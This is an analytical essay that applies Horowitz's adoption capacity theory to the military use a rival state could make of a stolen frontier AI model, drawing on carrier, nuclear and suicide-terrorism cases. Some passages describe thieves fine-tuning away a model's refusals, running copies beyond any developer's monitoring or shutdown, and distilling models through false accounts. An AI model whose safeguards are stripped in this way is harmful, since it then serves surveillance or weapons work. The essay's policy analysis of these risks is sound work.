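# Adoption Capacity Theory and the Military Value of a Stolen AI Model

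## What a thief of an AI model gets

Adoption capacity theory, from political science, explains why some armed forces adopt a major military innovation early while others adopt it late or never. The American political scientist Michael Horowitz set it out in 2010. He argued that adoption depends on how much money the innovation costs and how much an armed force has to reorganize itself to use it. Horowitz developed the theory using cases such as the aircraft carrier and nuclear weapons. It is also relevant to a newer problem, the theft of an advanced AI model by a rival state, because it implies that an armed force can obtain a technology and still get little military use out of it.

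Suppose hackers working for such a state steal a copy of a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence, from an American AI company. What new things can that state's armed forces do a month later? The answer depends first on what the hackers took.

### Weights, inference, fine-tuning and agents

Physically, a stolen AI model is a file of numbers. A model of the kind behind ChatGPT consists of these numbers, called weights, and a layout that determines how they combine to turn an input into an output. To set the weights, a developer trains the model by running billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through it and repeatedly adjusting the numbers to improve its predictions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the research by an international group of experts, this first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of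 thousands of specialized chips. Helen Toner, in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), estimated that the weights of a leading model fill only several terabytes, so copying them out of a company's network is hard but possible. Toner leads the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board.

Running the finished model is called inference. It happens every time someone asks a chatbot a question or an intelligence analyst has a model summarize a report. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on narrower material, and it takes much less computing than the original training. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiological images, and a navy might use maintenance records or sonar data.

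An AI agent is a model connected to tools and set up to carry out multi-step tasks. The definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes creating files, taking actions on the web and delegating work to other agents, with little or no human oversight. The model cannot do any of this without scaffolding, the software that developers write around it to supply memory, a browser and instructions for using them. Ordinary products also combine models with other software. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content filters. The hackers who copied the model do not have the system unless they also took the software around it.

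### What the theft delivers

The standard account of why weights matter most comes from RAND (2024), an American research organization, whose report on securing model weights drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. RAND argues that all the expensive inputs end up in the weights: the computing, the data and the tricks that researchers discover during training. Reported training costs at the time were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Anyone reproducing the weights has to pay for all of those inputs again. A thief who has the weights needs only the architecture, which is the layout into which the weights fit, and computing power for inference, which RAND then put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

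How much trouble the architecture causes depends on what else the hackers stole. In an informal forum discussion, *How useful could stolen AI model weights be*, one contributor pointed out that a weights file normally lists its blocks of numbers with their sizes, and often with useful names, so an engineer can infer much of the layout. Another guessed that a thief with only the numbers might need anything from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how novel the design was. The same contributor recalled that engineers had needed a fair amount of effort to get Gemma, a Google model, working properly, even with a paper describing it and a faulty implementation to start from. This contributor still thought the extreme case unrealistic, since the thieves could probably steal important parts of the code too. RAND's report supports that view, because it describes the architecture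 as a small piece of information that many employees need to know and an engineer can memorize.

Once the model runs, the thief has its abilities without the research team, the months of work or the training bill, and can modify it at will, as Toner told the senators. A company that sells access to a model over the internet can see users' requests and close their accounts, but nobody outside can monitor a copy on the rival's own machines or switch it off. The rival's armed forces can also give it secret documents without showing them to a foreign firm. They can remove the model's safeguards too, and Dave Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, expects thieves to fine-tune away a model's refusals and then use it for purposes such as mass surveillance or weapons development.

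The value of the theft depends heavily on which model the thief takes. Banerjee argues that the weights of a model already on sale are worth little extra if freely downloadable models are only a couple of months behind. He sees more value in an unreleased model, above all one that speeds up AI research, because a lagging country could use it to catch up or overtake. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* also focuses on unreleased models and names the Chinese military as a possible beneficiary. The two cases are quite different for an armed force, because a stolen model that speeds up research would help the state's AI laboratories first and its soldiers only later, through whatever those laboratories built.

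### What stays behind

Toner divides what an AI company has to protect into the model and three inputs used to make it: algorithms, data and hardware. A thief who steals the model's weights gets little of these inputs.

The algorithmic secrets are the recipes for training, along with a lot of practical know-how and untested ideas. Many of these secrets could be written in a sentence or two. Banerjee judges that stolen weights reveal the architecture but little else about how the developer built the model, unless the company trained it on internal documents, in which case a thief might extract some of the secrets by asking the model about them. The training data include trillions of words of text, examples that experts wrote by hand, and large collections of human ratings of a model's answers. Stealing the weights provides no hardware, and even stolen chip designs are of limited use without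 the most advanced factories, the vast majority of which belong to the Taiwanese company TSMC.

So the thief can run and adapt this model, but cannot make its successor the way the developer will. The copy also becomes outdated. Developers keep improving a model after release by fine-tuning it further and connecting it to databases of recent facts, and the stolen copy gets none of these improvements. The thief lacks the engineers who know where the model fails and what to do about it. How much this matters depends on the thief. China has AI companies whose staff could write the missing software and keep a foreign model working. A state without such an industry would have to hire people who could do this or go without.

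Thieves have also gone after the other assets separately, and Toner lists three cases. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging and took details of how the company builds its technology. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, of taking confidential files, many of them about Google's AI chips. In April 2026 hackers stole four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to the leading American laboratories.

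### Whether any state has done it

As of December 5, 2026, no government or company appears to have publicly confirmed that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights. RAND counted one leak, and arguably two, of a model among the most capable of its day: Meta's language model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral, reported in January 2024. Neither leak is known to have been a state operation.

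This silence is weak evidence that nothing has happened. RAND noted that most intrusions by advanced attackers last for years before discovery, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the great majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The defenses do not look strong either, so the overnight theft, though hypothetical, is plausible. RAND's report listed 38 methods of attack in nine categories and defined five levels of security, each matched to a more capable class of attacker. On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported, citing security reviews, that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models remain vulnerable to Chinese and other state hackers. Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to its systems, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). Hamza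 Faisal writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (2026) that both companies sit at or just below level 3, which should stop criminals but not a capable state. He adds that Anthropic, in an August risk report, had put state attackers who use previously unknown software flaws outside the scope of its current safeguards.

### Distillation and open-weight models

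With no confirmed theft to study, people who argue about stolen models mostly draw on evidence about two other ways of acquiring one.

In distillation, a developer sends large numbers of prompts to a strong model, collects the answers and trains a weaker model on them. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, describes four methods. The developer can have the strong model write new training examples, or extract its step-by-step reasoning and train on that. It can also use the strong model to remove errors from existing data, or to grade the weaker model's attempts at hard problems. AI companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is over competitors who distill another company's models through false accounts and against the terms of service.

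Distillation produces a different model, with its own weights, that imitates some of what the original does. As Toner stressed, it cannot steal a model whole. Since it needs a stronger model to copy from, it cannot by itself push a developer past the frontier. But the volumes of data are large. Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges, through over 24,000 accounts, to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. One researcher cited by CNAS estimates that this amounts to 150 to 400 billion tokens. By comparison, the research group Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 model was fine-tuned on only about 6.4 billion tokens.

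In September 2026, the NSA (the American signals intelligence agency), CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency) and the FBI issued a joint advisory on large-scale distillation by Chinese companies. They named six companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three Anthropic had named, and accused them of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The companies allegedly reach the models through gray-market resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide their customers' identities. The agencies advised American developers to detect such traffic, share intelligence about it and, when they suspect distillation, subtly alter their models' answers to make the copied data less useful.

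The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy, but Toner had told the Senate five months earlier that it was unlikely to be the sole or even the main reason why Chinese developers keep up. Her view is safer on the public evidence. The agencies inferred the importance of distillation from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show how much effort the companies made but not how much capability they gained. CNAS, which regards the threat as serious, concedes that measuring the gain directly would require training the same Chinese model with and without the distilled data, and that outsiders have neither the model nor the data. The advisory is also imprecise in places. For example, it lists GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025. The agencies may have secret evidence that settles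 the question.

The advisory has a larger limitation on the military question because it is about commercial companies and the American lead in technology. SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models* (2026) does cover an allegation that distillation also contributes to military applications. But a distillation campaign can show only that Chinese developers want what American models produce, not what an army would do with a stolen model.

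Open-weight models are more informative here, because their developers publish the weights for anyone to download. An armed force that downloads such a model gets most of what a thief gets: it can run the model in private, fine-tune it on secret material and remove the refusals. It usually also gets things a thief may lack, such as software that runs the model properly and a description of its architecture. However, every opponent can download the same file, and the best models are generally not available this way. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) reported that China has embraced open-weight models and that researchers think this is narrowing its gap with the United States.

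Armed forces' use of open-weight models is therefore the closest thing to an observable test of the overnight theft. If an army struggles to use a free, well-documented model, a stolen one that is harder to run will not obviously serve it better. If the army already benefits greatly from the free model, the theft adds only the stolen model's advantage over it.

### Technology, innovation and power

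Writers on AI theft often move straight from possession of a model to military advantage. CNAS, for instance, warns that Chinese AI able to match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 will make intrusions by Chinese state hackers faster, easier to scale and harder to detect. That may well be right, but it assumes that hackers who have the technology will use it effectively. The wider debate also assumes that effective use brings power over an opponent.

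A state has the technology when it can run the model. The technology becomes a military innovation when the state's forces organize and fight differently because of it. The state gains power when that change lets it get its way against an opponent who is also adapting. In the familiar example of the tank, France had about as many tanks as Germany in 1940, and many of them had better armor and guns. But Germany had concentrated its tanks in divisions with radios, motorized infantry and air support, and it defeated France in six weeks. The German army had built a new way of fighting around the tank, which mattered so much partly because the French command could not react in time.

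A month might be enough for the first stage. Competent engineers with the right chips could have the stolen model running, and some staff officers might be using it to translate intercepted messages or write software. An innovation would require more. For example, commanders might have to let agents do planning work that now occupies whole staffs, and promote officers for supervising them well. Power is even further off, because the American company still has the model. So do its customers, who may already have used it to find and repair the flaws that the thief hopes to exploit.

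The distance between the stages varies considerably with how the model is used. In December 2026 the New York Times reported that hackers with suspected ties to China had used an AI-powered tool called Artex to break into several US agencies, including sensitive networks at the CIA and the FBI. The account that AsiaOne carried does not connect the tool to stolen weights, but it suggests that some uses may need little reorganization, since a service that already breaks into foreign networks can give its existing operators a better tool. A theory about the difficulty of organizational change is less relevant in such a case than it would be if the same state tried to rebuild its army's command system around AI agents.

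## Adoption capacity theory and how it has been tested

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Horowitz treats money and reorganization as separate requirements for adopting a military innovation. Stealing an AI model saves the thief much of the money but doesn't make its armed forces any better at reorganizing. This should reassure the victim only to the extent that Horowitz is right about organizations. The book won several prizes, but the evidence on that point is mixed.

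### Money and organizational capital

Horowitz dates each major military innovation from its "demonstration point", the first time a state uses the innovation and others can see roughly what it can do. For nuclear weapons this was the bombing of Hiroshima. Other states then respond, and adoption often follows an S-shaped curve, in which a few risk-takers adopt first, then the majority, then the stragglers.

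Financial intensity is Horowitz's term for how much an innovation costs to adopt. He judges it by the unit cost of the hardware and by whether the underlying technology is commercial or purely military, two indicators he restated in his 2018 article *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*. An army can buy roughly the same trucks or computers that businesses buy, but aircraft carriers have no commercial market, so a navy has to pay for the whole industry that produces them.

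The other requirement, organizational capital, is harder to define. Horowitz borrowed the idea from business research, where it means whatever makes a firm worth more than its physical assets. For an armed force, it means the ability to change doctrine, education and training when warfare changes. *Book Review*, in the Yale Review of International Studies, describes the three indicators he uses to measure it.

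One factor is how broadly a force defines its critical task, the political scientist James Q. Wilson's term for what an organization believes its central job to be. A force that defines its job as winning campaigns can change its methods more easily than one that defines its job as fighting tank battles. Horowitz's example of a narrow task is the US Army in Vietnam, whose commitment to overwhelming firepower led it to measure success by body counts and made counterinsurgency methods hard to adopt. He rates the Marines' critical task as broader than the Army's, and he uses internal documents to make such judgments.

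Horowitz also looks at how much of its budget a military spends on experimentation and how old the military is. The argument about age comes from the economist Mancur Olson, who thought that bureaucracies accumulate layers and people who can block decisions as they get older. A lost war or a revolution can clear these away, so Horowitz counts a military's age from its last major defeat or change of regime.

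All three indicators are based on a finding about companies. Clayton Christensen studied makers of disk drives, and Rebecca Henderson studied makers of equipment for printing circuits on chips. In both industries, established firms did well with sustaining innovations, which improved what they already made, and badly with disruptive ones, which required new routines. Their expertise led them to overlook the new product, and their experts had reasons to resist it. In an air force, those experts might be fighter pilots, whose status depends on flying.

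Horowitz predicts whether a state can adopt an innovation by comparing the money and organizational capital it requires with what the state has. A state that exceeds both requirements should be able to adopt the innovation, while one that falls short may try and fail. He estimates the organizational capital required from the state or group that used the innovation first, reasoning that this user evidently had enough. He also allows for a state's geography, the threats it faces, its domestic politics and its information about the innovation, but he does not try to explain why some states want an innovation more than others.

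### Who should gain from which innovation

Expensive innovations should spread slowly and strengthen states that are already rich, while cheap ones threaten those states because more rivals can afford them. Innovations that require a lot of reorganization should also spread slowly, and the first state to master one should keep its lead for longer. These innovations can hurt the richest states, whose large bureaucracies are hard to change, and help smaller states that can reorganize more easily. Classifying innovations by both their cost and the amount of reorganization they require gives four kinds.

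| Money | Reorganization | Spread | First mover's lead | Who benefits | Horowitz's case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Very slow | Long | Rich states whose forces can also change | Carrier warfare |
| High | Low | Slow until costs fall | Shorter | Rich states generally | Nuclear weapons |
| Low | High | Uneven, with flexible organizations first | Long against rigid rivals | Small or new organizations | Suicide terrorism |
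| Low | Low | Fast | Short | Challengers who could not afford earlier weapons | None |

The remaining case in the book, the battleship fleets of the early twentieth century, required a moderate amount of both money and reorganization. None of the four cases tests the combination of low cost and little reorganization. This gap matters for stolen software because some uses of it may fit that combination.

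The speed at which an innovation spreads also affects wars. Horowitz expects wars to be shorter when only one side has the innovation, which can happen if it spreads slowly. If it spreads quickly, both sides fight with it and the war is likely to be more intense.

A state that cannot adopt an innovation has other choices. It can counter the innovation, as many navies did when they bought submarines and anti-ship missiles instead of carriers. It can also join an alliance with or against the leading state, or move toward neutrality. Not copying a rival can be a sensible spending decision, because countering may require less money and less reorganization than copying.

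### The Royal Navy and the aircraft carrier

The best-known story of organizational failure in this field is about the British navy, which introduced the world's first aircraft carrier, HMS *Furious*. During the First World War, British naval airmen attacked anchored ships with torpedoes, scouted for the fleet and, by 1918, raided targets on land from the sea. According to *Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation* (van Tol, 1997), Britain was so far ahead that in late 1917 it sent the United States the design of its own first purpose-built carrier. Jan van Tol, an American naval officer, based his account on a study for the Pentagon.

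In April 1918, Britain merged the flying services of its army and navy into a new Royal Air Force, according to the Maritime Foundation's *The role of the aircraft carrier*. The pilots who had experimented with carrier attacks moved to it as a group. The navy kept the ships but lost control of the aircraft and most of the people who understood them.

The new service based its case for existing on strategic bombing, the idea that bombers could win wars by themselves. It promoted officers who believed in this, and flying from ships was bad for an officer's career. Money for aircraft was tight, and a plane for the navy meant one fewer for other purposes, so the air force consistently opposed increasing the carriers' capacity. If the navy disagreed, it had to appeal to the Air Ministry, which was often hostile.

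The officers who stayed in the navy accepted aircraft, but they were certain that the planes' job was to find the enemy fleet, bring it to battle and tell the battleships' gunners where their shells were landing. This was a narrow critical task in Horowitz's sense, and the navy had few ways of finding out that it was too narrow. Its staff colleges had little prestige, and senior officers tended to assume that they had been promoted because they knew the answers. The navy also could not afford to replace its early carriers, whose physical limits shaped the aircraft it could use and the tactics it could try. Van Tol concludes that the navy was drawing the wrong lessons from unsuitable ships.

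In the United States a similar campaign for a separate air force failed, so the navy kept its aviators. It set up a Bureau of Aeronautics for them in 1921, which Admiral William Moffett ran until his death in 1933. A 1925 law required carrier captains to be aviators, which gave young pilots a route to senior rank. Moffett also accepted a high rate of aircraft damage in training in order to find out what worked.

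Much of the thinking took place at the Naval War College, where officers played out carrier battles as war games. The games suggested that a carrier's striking power depended on how many aircraft it could get into the air. In 1925 Moffett sent Joseph Reeves, who had headed the college's tactics department, to the experimental carrier USS *Langley* to test this idea at sea. Reeves worked out how to launch and land more planes, and the college then used data from the fleet's exercises in its games.

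These changes were slow. Van Tol dates the mature American concept, carriers as an independent striking force against ships and land targets, to 1944. Battleships kept their leading place into the 1940s partly because bombs in the 1920s did not sink warships, and naval aircraft could not have carried bombs that did. The American advantage came from having people, careers and methods in place that could turn better engines and bombs into a new kind of fleet when they arrived, not just from recognizing the carrier's potential sooner.

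The Royal Navy regained its air arm in May 1939, four months before the war. According to *Naval Aviation Development in World War II* (Lockhart 2018), some of its fighters were land planes fitted with arrestor hooks for deck landings, and the Seafire, a naval version of the Spitfire, often crashed on landing. The British required naval fighters to carry a second crewman to navigate, and the added weight reduced their performance. By the end of the war, most of the British Pacific Fleet's air wings flew American Hellcats, Corsairs and Avengers, and the fleet fought near Okinawa as a single task force under American command.

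Military Strategy Magazine's *War on the Waves* gives the standard reading that the American, Japanese and British navies faced similar technological opportunities but differed in their institutional capacity to exploit them. The history supports this, and also shows that a head start in the technology need not last. It fits Horowitz's indicators less well. The British navy had a narrow critical task and a lack of experiments, but it was also short of money, and the most damaging change was the government's decision to give its aircraft to another service. Organizational age does not help explain the outcome. Neither Britain nor the United States had lost a major war or changed its regime for more than a century, so both navies were old by this measure, but only the British navy fell behind.

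The Royal Navy was also capable of invention. Hone, Friedman and Mandeles point out in *The Development of the Angled-Deck Aircraft Carrier* that it developed the angled flight deck, the steam catapult and the optical landing aid before the US Navy did. Together these made it practical to fly high-performance jets from ships. The Royal Navy was poor at finding a new role for carriers in the 1920s but very good at improving them later, once their role was settled. A single score for a navy's organizational capital would not show this difference.

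### Carriers after 1945, nuclear weapons and battleships

Horowitz asks why so few countries adopted carrier warfare after 1945. It required more money and reorganization than any of his other cases, and carrier technology spread further than carrier warfare did. Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a review that follows the book closely, reports that most naval powers gave up competing, sided with the United States or tried to counter its carriers by other means. The Soviet Union is the most useful example because it had money and naval experts who had learned from Germany's experience, yet it could not build a comparable carrier. Al Jundi's *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a summary in an Emirati military magazine, reports that Horowitz attributed this partly to a carrier navy requiring more organizational capacity than the Soviet Navy had.

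The result depends on a strict definition of success. According to the Yale Review of International Studies, Horowitz seems to require a supercarrier with its full group of escorts, so France's smaller *Charles de Gaulle* does not count. If adoption means doing what the US Navy does on the same scale, very few navies will count as adopters, whatever prevents the others from adopting.

Nuclear weapons are a test of how cost affects adoption when the organizational demands are low. Even a crude bomb gives a state enormous power without requiring it to rebuild its army. Horowitz found that cost held back the spread of nuclear weapons for decades and widened the gap between the major powers and the rest. As knowledge spread and more scientists gained experience, the cost fell and more states could afford a program. A state can also invest in a nuclear program gradually, which it cannot do with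 a carrier fleet. Many countries that could have built a bomb instead accepted American protection and the obligations that came with it.

The case is hard to interpret because that last group could have adopted and chose not to. The Yale reviewer adds the opposite example of North Korea, which has one of the world's poorest economies and built nuclear weapons anyway. Falling costs explain some of this, but a government can also decide to spend a far larger share of its income on weapons. Financial capacity therefore depends partly on how badly a state wants the weapon, a factor Horowitz leaves outside the theory.

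The battleship case concerns the fleets that followed HMS *Dreadnought*, the fast, all-big-gun ship that Britain launched in 1906. Horowitz rates the money and reorganization they required as moderate and finds that these fleets spread about as he would expect. *Dreadnought* made older battleships obsolete, and Britain owned more of them than any other country. Germany had a smaller old fleet to replace or abandon, so after an initial period of inferiority it could catch up with Britain faster than before.

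### Suicide terrorism as a test of organizational capital

Suicide terrorism allows a cleaner test of the theory than aircraft carriers or atom bombs do. An attack costs about $150 in materials, so money can hardly explain which groups use the method. If some groups cannot adopt it, the reason should lie in their organization or circumstances.

A group that adopts suicide terrorism has to recruit differently, drop much of its training in escape and interrogation, and persuade members to accept certain death. It also loses experienced members. FPRI's *The History and Future of Suicide Terrorism* (2008), a talk in which Horowitz set out the argument for a general audience, gives the example of the Provisional IRA, an Irish republican group that had made its members' survival part of its purpose and could not easily tell them to kill themselves. Fatah, the Palestinian organization led by Yasser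 Arafat, adopted the method only during the uprising that began in 2000, years after its rival Hamas. The new method threatened the standing that Fatah's members had earned through hijackings, kidnappings and remote attacks.

Horowitz tested the theory statistically in *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations*, an article published the same year as the book. He began with 823 terrorist groups active between 1968 and 2006. To exclude groups that existed only on paper or formed for a single attack, he kept those that had carried out more than one attack and killed at least one person. This left 233 groups, of which 41 had used suicide attacks. He had no systematic data on the groups' experiments or critical tasks, so he used organizational age, measured as the number of years from a group's founding to 2006, as a proxy for organizational capital.

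Horowitz then used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an outcome change with each variable. With age as the only variable, the coefficient was −0.066, so each extra year of a group's age lowered the odds of adoption by about 6 percent. The effect remained after he controlled for the groups' motivations, location and links to Al Qaeda. It was concentrated among religious groups, whose probability of adopting fell from 50 to 60 percent in their first five years to 27 percent at year fifteen and 15 percent at year twenty-two. Among non-religious groups, the probability was at most 7.5 percent in the early years, and age had no significant effect.

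Horowitz argues that religion mattered so much because religious networks carried practical knowledge from one group to another. Nearly every adopter had some link to an earlier one. In 1992 Israel deported 415 Palestinians to Lebanon, and Hamas members among them apparently trained there with Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shiite group that had run the first suicide bombing campaign. Al Qaeda had money, weapons and committed members but still needed training, so Osama bin Laden sent operatives to learn from Hezbollah too before the 1998 attacks on American embassies in East Africa.

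### The Gillis' critique and Horowitz's replies

*The spread of military innovations*, a 2014 article by the political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli, reanalyzed the suicide terrorism case and concluded that it does not support the theory. Horowitz replied in January 2015, and the Gillis answered him. They object to this test of the theory but do not deny that organizations matter for military innovation, and they have argued elsewhere that organizational demands slow the spread of armed drones.

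The most damaging point Gilli and Gilli (2015) make in *Authors' Response* is that Horowitz's measure of a group's age really records when the group was founded. Two groups that were each active for a single year, one founded in 1983 and the other in 2005, are counted as 23 years old and one year old, although neither had time to build a bureaucracy. The 27 percent probability at "year fifteen" is therefore the figure for religious groups founded around 1991, whatever their age when they first considered a suicide attack. And 18 of the 41 adopters formed after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when suicide bombing was famous and wars in Afghanistan and Iraq were producing groups that wanted to use it. These groups may have adopted it because they were more flexible than older ones, or just because of when they formed.

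Horowitz answered that the theory's central prediction concerns whether a group existed before the innovation did. In the passage the Gillis quote, he wrote that "groups founded before 1981 should be less likely to adopt" than later ones. He also tried another measure of age, controlled for the last year in which a group was active, and dropped groups that had disappeared before 1987. His reply can explain the case of the Provisional IRA, which had twelve years of habits by 1981. But it gives no reason to expect a group founded in 2003 to adopt more readily than one founded in 1985, and differences of that kind contribute to his result. His original article had tried to answer the objection in advance with a table of each adopter's age when it first used the method. Many were young even in the 1980s, but the table contains only adopters, so it cannot show that young groups adopted at a higher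 rate than old ones.

The Gillis also proposed replacing age with size, because Christensen's work on disruptive innovation is about large firms. They sorted groups into four bands, from fewer than 100 members to more than 10,000, and found that size had either no effect on adoption or a positive one, whereas they took the theory to imply a negative one. Horowitz objected that his theory never depended on size and that the bands were too wide, since one runs from 100 members to 1,000. His argument is the stronger one. His 2010 article did suggest in a footnote that size might reduce adoption, but its main argument rested on age and on people with the power to block change, so the finding on size counts more against a possible extension of the theory than against the theory itself.

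The dispute over motives is harder to settle. Horowitz had assumed that all terrorist groups had reason to consider suicide attacks because they live under constant threat of extinction. The Gillis saw no grounds for this assumption. A group facing a weakly defended enemy can do without suicide bombers, and counting it as unable to adopt makes the theory look better supported than it is. They measured incentive by the number of tanks and other armored vehicles per hundred soldiers in the enemy's army. Groups facing more mechanized armies were more likely to adopt. When the Gillis included this measure, the theory's key variable was no longer significant at the conventional 5 percent level in seven of nine models.

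Horowitz replied that tanks are largely irrelevant because suicide bombers mostly attack fixed targets such as bases and police stations. He added that the data on armored vehicles stop in 2001, before the worst decade of suicide bombing. The Gillis granted that the measure was imperfect but thought that an army rich in armored vehicles would probably use some of them to guard its bases. They also reported that 64.5 percent of suicide attacks hit security targets and 12.2 percent political ones, most of which are well protected. They had deliberately left out the years after 2001 because countries that feared suicide attacks had increased their military spending by then.

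The criticism of the age variable and the general complaint about motives both still hold after Horowitz's replies, even if tanks are a rough measure of motive. Together they remove most of the statistical support that this case gave the theory, but they do not refute it. If founding date is as bad a measure of flexibility as the Gillis maintain, its lack of significance in their models is also weak evidence about flexibility. A better test would follow each group year by year, recording its actual age, its enemies and how many suicide campaigns it had seen by then, to examine when it adopted suicide attacks. The Gillis call for more precise data on age and more work on exposure.

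### Unable or unwilling

The Provisional IRA's case shows how hard it is, even with good documents, to tell whether a group could not adopt a method or did not want to. Its criteria for a successful operation included the safety of its volunteers, which supports Horowitz's explanation, but also public reaction and low civilian casualties. Stathis Kalyvas and Ignacio Sánchez-Cuenca have argued that the group avoided suicide attacks because killing civilians would have lost it the local support it depended on. Horowitz counters that it could have hit only military targets, as the Tamil Tigers of Sri Lanka largely did. That is a fair answer about civilians, but it does not show that the group ever wanted to use suicide attacks and was unable to.

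Braun and Genkin (2014), in *Cultural Resonance and the Diffusion of Suicide Bombings*, argue that groups from collectivist cultures adopt suicide bombing more easily, partly because they find it easier to recruit attackers. This difference in capacity has little to do with a group's age or bureaucracy.

The best evidence of inability comes from actors that tried and failed. The Soviet Union spent money on a navy to rival the American one, so lack of interest does not explain its weakness in carriers. Horowitz mentions that the FARC, a Colombian guerrilla group, reportedly attempted suicide attacks without success. Such cases are more informative than those of states and groups that never tried, but they are much rarer, and armed forces have good reason to hide them.

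### The problem of circularity

A researcher who explains an organization's adoption of an innovation by its capacity can't also use the adoption as proof of that capacity. The Yale reviewer thinks the theory makes this circular reasoning easy because Horowitz never defines organizational capital tightly. Horowitz recognized the problem, and wrote in the 2010 article that a researcher must measure a group's capacity just before the innovation appears, separately from whether the group later adopts it.

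Horowitz sometimes explained adoption by a trait he had not measured beforehand. To explain why the Tamil Tigers, who were not a religious group, became the most prolific suicide bombers of the period to 2003, he suggested that they might have had an especially broad strategic outlook because their insurgency began at the start of the suicide bombing era. He had no measure of that outlook from before they adopted the method. Inferring what a method requires from the groups that adopted it can also be circular. Horowitz infers that suicide attacks suit young organizations partly because Hezbollah turned to them almost as soon as it formed, but Hezbollah is also one of the adopters in the data that are supposed to confirm this.

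Rival theories that explain adoption by threats alone have the same weakness. As Horowitz points out, if a state builds a weapon, an analyst can always say that it must have felt threatened.

### What to measure before the outcome is known

A fair prediction about whether an army will adopt a new technology has to name a particular use of it. It should also say how much of the force must be using it, and by what date. Without these details, "Will this army adopt AI?" is too vague to answer, as is "Has France adopted the aircraft carrier?"

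The forecaster next estimates the cost of that use, including whatever the force can buy commercially, and then the organizational changes it requires. Horowitz usually infers these changes from the first mover, but a really new innovation does not have one. In 2018 he wrote that nobody had yet used AI in a way that counted as a military innovation. Without a first mover, the forecaster has to identify which jobs would change, which new specialists the force would have to recruit, and which officers would lose authority.

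A forecaster needs to measure the force's own capacity using evidence from before the technology arrives. Planning documents can show how narrowly the force defines its job, and budgets how much it spends on experiments. Its record with earlier innovations is also useful, as long as the forecaster includes the failures. The number of years since its last defeat is the easiest of Horowitz's indicators to collect, but it deserves the least weight, given the carrier case and the Gillis' critique.

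Interest and access to know-how need separate measures. Orders, trials and new units show that a force wants the innovation, and without them its failure to adopt is not evidence that it was unable to. Contact with people who already use the technology also matters, since Al Qaeda had almost everything else it needed before it went to Hezbollah for know-how. The forecaster should also say in advance what would count against the theory, such as an old force with a narrow idea of its job reorganizing itself around a demanding new technology within a few years.

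## The case that the rival's organization limits the gain

Horowitz built his theory around complete military innovations such as carrier warfare, and AI does not fit it neatly. In his 2018 article *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, he calls AI "the ultimate enabler" and compares it to electricity and the internal combustion engine. An army can use AI to steer a drone, pick out tanks in satellite pictures, or help a headquarters coordinate a battle, and these uses require very different things of the army. Horowitz therefore applies the theory to particular uses. For each one, he asks how it might change the way armies fight, which organizations could implement it, and how fast it would spread.

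He expects organizations to matter more than the technology, and concludes from decades of research into military innovation that "it is how militaries use a technology that makes a difference". One of his examples is Prussia. In the mid-nineteenth century every country in Europe had access to railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time, but the Prussian army was the first to work out how to combine them to move large forces quickly. France would have gained little by stealing a Prussian rifle, because in 1870 its infantry already had a better one. It lacked a staff that could mobilize an army by rail. Other armies later reorganized to get the same benefits, so Prussia's advantage was temporary.

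### What theft leaves to pay

To gain a military advantage from AI, a state has to obtain a suitable model and then change its forces so that they can use it. Stealing a model avoids most of the cost of developing one, but the state still has to make those changes. Horowitz named hacking as one way for AI to spread, because a finished algorithm is software. A state has no comparable way to acquire another military's organizational changes, such as a restructured air force.

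Under the theory, theft can still be useful. A state with flexible forces but no means of training a frontier model should gain a great deal from stealing one, while a state with rigid forces should gain much less. A state that could have trained a similar model itself saves money and time.

How much a rival must reorganize to benefit from a stolen model depends on the use. Horowitz treats image analysis, such as the Pentagon's Project Maven for processing drone video, as a sustaining use. Software that labels video faster doesn't threaten high-status careers or change how the rest of the service works. If a stolen model did this job better than the existing software, the same analysts could use it in their current roles.

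Battle management software, which tracks forces across a whole operation and directs them or advises the commander who does, is harder to adopt. Horowitz expects even a semi-autonomous version to require new occupational specialties, and changes in recruiting, training and promotion that give authority to people who understand both operations and the software. Swarms of cheap drones would disrupt an air force still more. It would have to shift money from a few expensive jets to large numbers of expendable aircraft, and its fighter pilots could lose the status that now leads to the top jobs.

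As evidence of such resistance, Horowitz cites the X-47B, an experimental American drone that could take off from and land on a carrier by itself. The US Navy declined to develop it into an armed, stealthy aircraft and instead funded the MQ-25, a drone that refuels crewed jets. This looks like an organization protecting its pilots' role, although a navy short of tanker aircraft might have made the same choice without such resistance.

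A thief who takes an unreleased model before its owner's armed forces have used it has to discover the military uses as well as reorganize for them, without an example to study like the one Prussia gave the armies that copied it.

### Doctrine, data and bureaucracy

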